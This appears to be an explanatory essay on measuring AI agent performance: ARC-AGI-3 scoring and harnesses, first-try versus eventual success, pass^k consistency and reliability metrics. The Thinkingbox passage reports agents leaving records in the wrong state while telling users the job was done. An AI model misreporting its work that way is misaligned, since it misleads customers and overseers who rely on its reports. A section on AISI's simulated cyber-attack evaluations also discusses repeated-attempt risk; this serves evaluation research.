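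Whether later attempts succeed because of learning or extra chances probably depends largely on the kind of failure. Imagine that the chest on the far bank comes with six keys that look alike, and that the agent can try one key per attempt. An agent that remembers which keys it has tried will open the chest within three attempts half the time, and always within six. An agent that picks at random each time will succeed within three attempts 42% of the time and within six 67% of the time, so memory helps moderately. Now suppose one key is gold, and every fresh agent picks it first, but it doesn't fit. Agents without memory will fail on every retry, while an agent that remembers one failure can try a different key. In a third case, the right key is obvious, but the agent dropped it in the river. A fresh agent would probably succeed, and remembering the failure would help little.

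LEAF's traps resemble the gold key, and a failed attempt usually leaves evidence of the hidden cause, such as a key that won't turn clockwise. A failed purchase in WebShop is often less informative. The agent may learn that it got a partial score of 0.67, but not whether the product, the colour or the size was wrong. Several explanations fit the score, so the agent may choose the wrong one when it reflects on the failure.

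The two experiments also differ in ways unrelated to the failures. LEAF's agents still had the full session in view, so they could go back to the evidence if their first explanation was wrong, whereas Reflexion's written notes in VRL-Bench might omit the crucial detail. Most of the agents in LEAF also used stronger models. But a stronger model wasn't necessary for history to help, since even DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the two weakest agents in LEAF, gained 10.8 points.

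Reliable feedback also matters. Shinn and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 hard programming problems, and it solved 60% without Reflexion. When it reflected on its code and revised it without running tests, it solved only 52%, because it couldn't identify programs that were already correct and sometimes broke them. It stayed at 60% when it ran tests but didn't write reflections, and reached 68% when it did both.

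## How much experience does an agent need before it succeeds?

The amount depends on what counts as experience. An agent can reduce its attempts by taking more actions in each one, or reduce its actions by reasoning longer before it moves, so the ranking of two agents that solve the same tasks can depend on the unit. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unstated rules, counts actions and compares them with the number people needed on their first play. Leading models scored below 1% on it in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra was finishing almost every game, usually in fewer actions than a typical person who finished. It did this only with a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning, and scored 62.7% with a plainer one.

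### Attempts, actions and tokens

VRL-Bench's censored average counts attempts. In Retro Quest, Shahid and Rothe counted both iterations and interactions, and with Gemini their system cut iterations by 39% but interactions by 86%. Their system did better on both measures, but changing the unit can also reverse a ranking.

Suppose two agents both eventually open the chest on the far bank. Agent A reasons at length before every action and restarts as soon as something goes wrong. It opens the chest on its fourth attempt. Agent B reasons little before acting but never restarts, and it rows back and forth until the chest is open.

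| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 4 | 1 |
| Actions | 40 | 90 |
| Tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) | 80,000 | 27,000 |

Agent A uses fewer actions before it succeeds, while Agent B uses fewer attempts and tokens. The best unit for comparing them depends on the situation. Actions matter for a robot that can break things, because each one carries a risk. Attempts matter most if a person has to set up the scene again after each failure. Tokens matter to a company that pays for a model's output.

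A count of actions doesn't include reasoning, what the model learned in training, or what a human player learned before starting the game. The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, give an example of how much an action count can omit. PRO-LONG, a harness that keeps a game's history in an external log and retrieves only the relevant parts, used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised harnesses with similar ARC-AGI-3 scores.

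### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games, 110 of them private. Each turn, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a key, undo a move or click on a cell, though not every game offers all of these. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and AI players learn little more from their prompt than that this is a game and they should win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so players have to rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

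Each game has at least six levels and several mechanics. The first level is an easy introduction. Later levels are meant to be hard because the player must combine what they learned in earlier ones. The designers call this "difficulty through composition". In the game cd82, for example, the player has to turn a container the right way and then dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern.

The foundation tested nearly 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, with about ten people on most games. Each person played a game once and could restart the current level but not return to earlier ones. After 20 minutes, the testers prompted the player to finish. A game entered the benchmark only if at least two people completed it.

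When ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3 in March, it announced that humans score 100%. That means people can solve every game, not that a typical person does. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The counts add up to 145 completed games in 342 plays, a first-try success rate of 42%.

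### How the score works

An action is a move that affects the game. Reasoning, tool calls, and retries inside the model don't count. The total includes both the actions a player takes to learn how the game works and those taken to win it.

For each level, let $h$ be the human baseline and $a$ the agent's number of actions. The formula in the paper is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

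If the human baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, the ratio is 0.1, which is squared to give a level score of 1%. An agent that takes 20 actions scores 25%. Without the squaring, it would score 50%, which the designers thought too generous.

To limit costs in official runs, ARC Prize stops an agent at five times the human median, so the agent in this example would be stopped at 50 actions, before it reached 100, and would score zero on the level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level finished with exactly 50 actions would score only 4%. That is true of a single level, but the levels come in a fixed order, so an agent that gets stuck on the first one also loses the rest. For example, an agent that needs 60 actions for the first of five levels but could play the other four at human pace would score zero, when it would have scored over 93% without the limit.

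The score for a game is an average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1 and level 3 counts three times as much. The score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that finishes only the first three of five levels gets at most $(1+2+3)/15 = 40\%$, however quick it was.

At launch, the human baseline was the second-best player on each level. Matching that player sometimes depended on one lucky early choice, so in April 2026 ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player among those who completed the level. If four or five people did, this is the third best. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a single weak level would no longer keep an otherwise excellent player below 100% for the game. (The formula as printed caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow 132%.) Together,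 the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point, far too little to explain the later rise.

An AI can fall slightly short of the human median on a level and still score 100%, although ARC Prize writes that a 100% score means matching the median on every level. For example, an agent that earns 115% on the first four of five levels can take about 20% more actions than the median on the last one and still score 100%.

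Intermediate scores are harder to interpret because the formula combines efficiency with completion, so an agent that finishes the game can score lower than one that doesn't. An agent that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. An agent that matches people's action counts on the first three of five levels but never finishes the fourth scores 40%.

### From below 1% to 100%

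At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 two weeks later, and 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September. GPT-6.2 scored 100% on 17 November.

The latest scores come from two harnesses. The standard harness gives the model the information it needs to play and has it select which notes to carry forward. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own tools for managing long conversations. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses older parts of the record when it gets too long, a step developers call compaction.

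*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports results under both for several models, taken from ARC Prize's 4 December announcement. The table also includes the earlier scores.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
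| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2's score of 97.7% without naming the harness, but the run presumably used the adapter, since the score with the standard harness is much lower. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but trails it by two points with the adapter.

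Not every recent model does well on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4%. Yet their scores were close on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of puzzles that a model solves from examples without acting. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% there and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9%. The harness could explain part of the ARC-AGI-3 gap, but the gap suggests that finding a rule in given examples and finding one by acting are quite different abilities.

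Contestants in the 2026 ARC Prize competition had to run their agents offline on limited hardware. The winner of the ARC-AGI-3 track, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, according to Faisal, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open model that reached 75.56 on the public leaderboard. The agent tests its ideas about a game with short batches of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts in files it can read later. Its weights never change in response to the test games. These agents are designed for the contest, so their scores aren't comparable with those of the general-purpose models in the table.

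### Fewer actions than people, at a higher price

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median includes only testers who completed the level, so it is a higher standard than the average tester's performance.

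Before the launch, the organisers had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because even an agent that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person. They still see this gap in agents that search by brute force. The winner of the 2025 preview contest, for example, trained a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, and explored as many of them as possible. ARC Prize describes the pattern in frontier models as more binary. Once a model understands a game, it usually takes about as many actions as a person, so its score mostly reflects how many levels it understood.

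Ranking by cost would give a different order. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The run therefore cost more than 25 times as much per game as a person, though most of the person's fee pays for their time and willingness to take part.

With the standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from "none" to the maximum increased its score from 35.2% to 62.7% and cut the total cost from $49,791 to $26,098. This is probably because the model processes its notes and the current screen again at every turn, so reasoning that leads to fewer actions also saves money. However, the score didn't rise steadily with reasoning effort, since the "low" setting scored lowest, at 17.5%.

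### What the earlier models misunderstood

Between the launch and the July results, ARC Prize examined 160 recorded games and reasoning traces from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18% (*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). AI tools compared each trace with a written strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings.

Most often, a model noticed what an action did but drew the wrong conclusion about the game as a whole. In cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one action rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen another action apply paint. It never combined these into a plan to turn the container and then dip it, and it scored zero. This may not be only a failure of composition, because the model also had to discover that the goal was to copy the pattern in the corner. An agent that doesn't know the goal has no reason to choose that sequence.

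The models also mistook the games for others from their training. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as the arcade game Breakout, and wasted actions on moves that make sense only in Breakout.

In other runs, a model won a level for the wrong reason. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while mistakenly believing that a click teleported the active character, because the level happened to be forgiving. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, and Opus kept clicking on targets until the end. It had never learned the first level's skill, though someone who saw only the results might conclude that it had mastered the skill and couldn't extend it. Success on a part therefore doesn't prove that the agent can perform that part reliably.

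The two models tended to fail in different ways. Opus 4.7 settled on a theory quickly and kept it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and often named the right one, but didn't build a plan on it. In ar25, it identified the game's central mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger and Pong. The GPT-5.5 traces come from a special mode that prompted the model to describe its thinking, so its behaviour in the scored runs may have differed somewhat.

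### Two settings and a dispute about memory

OpenAI later argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the harness caused some of this confusion. Its researchers looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

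When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens. The higher score reflects both changes, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

GPT-5.5's habit of reopening questions may come from being unable to see its earlier reasoning. This is a guess, because OpenAI didn't publish a comparison for GPT-5.5. But the GPT-5.6 result shows that a very low score can come largely from missing memory. The 13.3% greatly understated how well the model could combine rules.

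OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, and one comparison that followed was misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the new 38.3% with Opus 5's official 30.2%, but OpenAI's figure is for the public games, while official scores use private ones. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the private set, so comparing 38.3% with 30.2% can't establish which model was better.

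The organisers had good reasons to use a minimal harness. If every model gets the same interface, differences between scores are more likely to reflect the models. A harness can also contain much of the solution. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Researchers at Duke University built a less extreme one after studying three public games. On a variant of another game, tr87, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that gains from these harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games, and that a future general AI should manage without them.

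OpenAI's settings are different because they weren't made for this benchmark. The Decoder quotes François Chollet, a founder of ARC Prize, as accepting general settings available to every customer but ruling out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates a "potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. Since September, ARC Prize has published scores from both harnesses.

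The standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, but the adapter is more informative for judging whether a model can combine what it has learned, because an agent can't combine rules that its harness has erased. Astra's results with reasoning effort set to "none" support this, since it scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% without it. That setting should leave little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit probably came from a better record of the game itself. The adapter runs were also 3.66 times faster overall, and used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved with both harnesses.

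### New combinations in a predictable world

Later levels count most toward the score, and they are meant to be difficult because they combine earlier lessons. A score near 100% is therefore good evidence that Astra can combine rules it has only just discovered. The low action counts strengthen this evidence, because an agent that finishes in about half as many actions as a typical successful player has few actions to spare for trying combinations at random. Random play wouldn't have been enough anyway, since the developers found that levels after the tutorial remained unbeaten through a million random steps.

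A low action count doesn't guarantee that an agent succeeded without mistakes. It can make a wrong move, undo it and still use fewer actions than the median person, since people also use actions to explore. The benchmark also doesn't test each rule separately before combining it with others, as a strict test of composition would.

In the PRO-LONG harness, where Astra could write and run code, one way it combined rules was to write programs that used them. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find a route, then another with rules for combat and a third that modelled the patrols. It used a separate script to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. In the standard harness, which has no such tools, Astra recorded positions and plans in its own compact notation, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes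 to two mechanisms. As with the recursive harnesses of Zhang and colleagues, explicit structure seems to have helped the model keep track of the parts.

This approach suits ARC-AGI-3 particularly well because its games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. One clear observation can establish a rule, and a plan that follows from correct rules will work every time. Key presses are also reliable, whereas Astra often fumbled its grasps in LEAF. Each level ends when the player reaches a fixed goal, but in many practical tasks it is unclear when the work is finished. ARC Prize lists these limits and doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

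Deterministic games can still be hard for these models, which kept playing into dead ends in LongPuzzleBench's puzzle games. Mistakes may do less harm in many ARC-AGI-3 games, since an undo action can reverse a bad choice with a few extra actions.

The combinations may also be less new to the models than they were to the human testers. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that companies' models had been trained on a lot of material resembling the two earlier ARC benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence includes a trace in which Gemini 3 used ARC's colour numbering, which the prompt never mentioned. To reduce this problem in ARC-AGI-3, the designers made the private games different from the public ones. A developer could still train a model on thousands of similar artificial games, and the test's action count would not include that practice.

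Researchers could learn more about composition from existing recordings by separating levels that introduce a new mechanic from any that only combine old ones. In ar25, for example, the second level adds a movable mirror axis, so an agent that fails there may not have discovered the axis. Failures on levels with nothing new to discover would be much better evidence that agents have trouble combining known rules. If agents needed many more actions than people only on those levels, their weakness would be in combining rules, even if their average efficiency across all levels looked similar to people's.

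## When is first-try success the right number to report?

First-try success is the right number to report when nobody can undo a failed attempt, or when a failure is likely to go unnoticed. If someone can check the work and throw away the bad attempts, eventual success is more useful. A service that does the same job again and again needs to know how often it succeeds every time. These measures can give opposite impressions of the same agent. Here are two invented agents whose attempts are independent:

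| Agent | One attempt | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| B | 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |

Agent A fails half the time but looks almost perfect if we count only its best attempt. Agent B fails far less often, but it will usually fail at least once in eight jobs.

### Work that someone can check, and work that happens once

Eventual success is a good measure for programming tasks with good tests, because a programmer can run the tests on every attempt and keep one that passes. Failed attempts waste only time and money. But the tests have to be reliable, especially when the task is hard for the agent. Suppose the tests pass every correct program and one in ten wrong ones, and the agent keeps trying until something passes. If half its programs are correct, the one it delivers will be correct 91% of the time. If only 5% are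 correct, that falls to 34%, because most of the programs that pass are wrong. A benchmark with a perfect answer key will therefore overstate what retries achieve for a user with weaker tests.

Customer service is different because an agent may not be able to undo a mistake. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had agents handle requests for a simulated shop and airline. In one task, a customer wants to exchange two items from an order. The shop allows only one exchange request per order, so the agent has to collect both items before submitting it. GPT-4o submitted a request for one item and then couldn't exchange the other. A retry with a restored database might have succeeded, but a real shop can't restore the customer's order that way. Shinn had earlier led the work on Reflexion, in which an agent retries a task using written lessons from failed attempts. *τ-bench* calls that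 approach unrealistic here because real agents "only have one chance to serve the user".

Retries also don't help if nobody knows the first attempt failed. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from CompWoB+, tested agents on Thinkingbox, a set of 507 business tasks such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. On average, 10% of a model's failures were cases where the agent successfully changed a record but left it in the wrong state. Sometimes the agent also reported that the job was done, and a customer who believes that report won't ask for another attempt.

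Thinkingbox fails any run that leaves an unwanted lasting effect, such as a refund on the wrong order, even if the agent also does what the customer asked. This standard is stricter than ordinary first-try success. It is looser than clean success because an agent can look up the wrong record and then find the right one without penalty. It suits work where only lasting effects matter. If a mistake can do harm even when the agent then corrects it, as when an agent shows one customer another's private data, clean success is the better measure.

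None of these measures reflects how bad a failure is. An agent that gives up and calls a human scores zero, and so does one that deletes the company's database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the severity of failures separately, because an average can hide a rare disaster. It also argues that the required reliability depends on whether someone checks the work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

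### Success every time

τ-bench introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task on all of k attempts. Yao and colleagues saw pass@k as a measure of whether an agent can find a solution, and wanted another measure for work that requires consistency. GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of its attempts at the shop tasks, but its chance of succeeding eight times in a row, averaged over the tasks, was below 25%. Another language model played the customer and worded its messages differently each time, so the repeats also tested whether the agent could handle changes in wording.

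As in *Bank-World*, the tasks evidently varied in difficulty. If every task had the same 61% success rate, eight straight successes would have occurred only 2% of the time.

Newer tests show how much agents differ in this respect. Li and colleagues gave each model 20 attempts at every Thinkingbox task. *MultiVerse* (2026) reports three runs for each of 23,760 combinations of model, harness and tool-use task. *cua-speedrun* (2026) includes five runs by GPT-6 Astra on each of 50 desktop-computer tasks.

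| Test | Agent | Attempts per task | Average success | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, shop tasks | GPT-4o | 8 | 61% | – | under 25% |
| Thinkingbox | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | – | 47.5% |
| Thinkingbox | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | – | 17.6% |
| Thinkingbox | Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| *MultiVerse* | Average of all combinations | 3 | 49.2% | 65.6% | 32.9% |
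| *cua-speedrun* | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 87.2% | 88.0% | 84.0% |

The last two columns can be compared only between tests with the same number of attempts, as in the Thinkingbox rows. There, Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points on average success and by 30 points on success in all 20 attempts. About 71% of Opus 5's successful attempts were on tasks it solved all 20 times, compared with 31% for Kimi-K3 and 21% for Qwen3.8-27B. A single success by Opus 5 is therefore much better evidence that it will succeed at the same task again than a single success by either of the other two models.

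For GPT-6 Astra on the desktop tasks, the choice of measure hardly matters. It solved 42 of the 50 tasks in all five runs and failed six every time, so only two had mixed results. Other agents are much less predictable, especially on hard tasks. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. In three runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 18 of the 32 easy tasks at least once and seven every time. It solved 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once, but only one every time.

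Equal eventual success can also hide a difference in consistency. *AM-Bench* (2026) gives agents incomplete or ambiguous instructions and runs each case three times. When a constraint was ambiguous, GPT-Sol and GLM-5.3 each succeeded at least once in 49.0% of cases, but GLM-5.3 succeeded all three times in 31.3% of cases and GPT-Sol in 25.5%.

A company can estimate how many customers its agent will fail from the agent's average success rate, but not from how often it succeeds on every attempt at a task. If 1,000 customers each make one request and the average success rate is 90%, the agent will fail about 100 of them, however consistent it is. Consistency does affect what the company can do about those failures. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent may fail on a fixed set of tasks or on a different set each time. If the set is fixed, the company can identify those requests and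 send them to a human, but it can't do that if the failures are random.

### Has reliability improved?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 165 tasks of GAIA, which require browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools or made some tool calls fail.

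From these runs they calculated twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness to changes, how well the agent predicts its own success, and safety. The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, this score ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 across the 15 agents, while their accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy improved rapidly over two years but reliability improved only slightly.

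The two scales aren't easy to compare, though. The least accurate agent already scored 0.92 out of 1 for robustness, because that measure divides accuracy under changed conditions by the agent's normal accuracy. An agent that is bad in all conditions can therefore score well on it. The overall score had limited room to rise because robustness, one of its three components, started near the maximum.

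Their measure of outcome consistency has a similar property. If $\hat p$ is the share of successful runs on a task, the task scores $(2\hat p-1)^2$, which is 1 when the agent always succeeds, 1 when it always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The least accurate agent scored 0.80, while an agent with 66.5% accuracy scored 0.69. This measure can supplement success every time but can't replace it. Princeton's *taubench airline* results page lists a score of 0.83 for GPT-5.5, so roughly five to seven of the 26 airline tasks had mixed results.

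*New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about an earlier version of the study, gives lower consistency scores of 30% to 75%. Those scores came from a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results. With the formula corrected and newer models added, the range is 55% to 87%.

The post also considers whether consistency will stop mattering once agents are accurate enough. It suggests that, for high-stakes autonomous work, this would take an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. Ordinary benchmarks are far too small to confirm such rates. To be 95% confident that an agent had reached even 99.9%, we would need to see it succeed at about 3,000 independent tasks without a failure.

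### Why tests of dangerous capabilities allow many attempts

A first-try rate can understate the risk from someone who uses an agent to do harm, because a determined attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. An agent that breaks into a network on 10% of its attempts will look harmless in most single tests. If an attacker runs it 20 times and the attempts are independent, it has an 88% chance of getting in at least once.

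The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) states how many attempts a model gets in its tests and how many tokens each attempt may use. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take people an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each and completed the whole attack in three. No earlier model had completed it. At a 30% success rate, a test with a single attempt would have missed this ability 70% of the time.

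AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published the following month, reports that a newer version of the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

Ten attempts are still too few to rule out a danger. If a model fails all ten, its true success rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made ten more attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

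Every model in a comparison also needs the same number of attempts. AISI gave some older models only five attempts with the full token budget. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but a 41% chance in five. The token budget for each attempt matters too, since Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens. For a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do.

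A failed attack can make the next attempt harder. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and an agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. On a defended network, the first failed intrusion might lead the defenders to close the hole. The first-try rate would then matter much more, so an evaluation of attacks on defended networks should report both first-try and eventual success.

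### Noise, resets and exploration

Even where first-try success is the right measure, the measured rate can be a poor estimate of an agent's true rate. The plain Gemini agent in Retro Quest succeeded on the first try in one of 30 runs, which left its true rate very uncertain. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), which tests agents on visual software such as games, one agent solved 11 of 29 game tasks on the first attempt (37.9%), 17 within two attempts and 18 within three. It solved ten of them on all three attempts. Its average success rate over the three attempts was therefore between 44% and 52%, so the first attempt was unlucky. If the first-attempt result had been reported with its 95% interval, 23% to 56%, readers could have seen how uncertain it was.

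Evaluators can reduce this noise by averaging the first tries of several fresh agents on each task. In *MultiVerse*, repeating a run with the same model, harness and task changed the outcome about 21% of the time, but the average success rate across all combinations moved by less than one point.

Repeating the same tasks doesn't replace adding more tasks. Li and colleagues calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, each with all 20 of its attempts, which gave a standard error of 1.9 points for Opus 5. Treating all 10,140 attempts as independent would have given about 0.5 points and made Opus 5's 1.1-point lead over GPT-5.4 look more meaningful than it is.

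Noise is especially misleading when developers try many versions of an agent and keep the one with the best score. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes three changes to a small coding agent that each appeared to add between 1.0 and 6.2 points in an initial test. On new tasks, two of the changes had slightly negative effects. The third gained 4.1 points but missed the significance threshold Nguyen had set beforehand. Using new tasks and a fixed threshold protects developers from choosing a version that just got lucky.

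A first-try rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. Suppose each run of an agent has a 50% chance of success, and its developer adds software that detects a failure, restores the starting state and runs the agent again, for up to three runs in total. If the developer counts all the runs as one attempt, the first-try rate rises to 87.5%, although the agent is no better at the task. Evaluators can prevent this confusion by stating a reset rule: what ends an attempt, what they restore, what the agent remembers and how many actions or tokens it may use. In Thinkingbox, every attempt starts from the same database in a separate session, so no changes carry over from earlier attempts.

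The hardest objection to answer is that first-try success can penalise sensible exploration. If the environment has a hidden cause, the best use of the first attempt may be to find it. In a hypothetical comparison, an explorer uses its first attempt mainly to test how the environment works, while a steady agent always follows the standard plan. The explorer succeeds on 20% of first attempts. On later attempts, it succeeds 90% of the time if it can see its history and 20% if it can't. The steady agent succeeds on 50% of its attempts with or without its history.

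| Agent | First attempt | Within two attempts | Within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer with its history | 20% | 92% | 99% |
| Explorer without memory | 20% | 36% | 49% |
| Steady agent, with or without memory | 50% | 75% | 88% |

Reporting the whole curve over attempts would show the explorer's advantage, and the memory-free control would show that this advantage came from what the agent had learned. Evaluators should also say whether they told the agent how many attempts it had, because exploring is a poor strategy for an agent with only one. The steady agent is still better for issuing a refund, but the explorer is better for a robot that can practise safely before it starts work.
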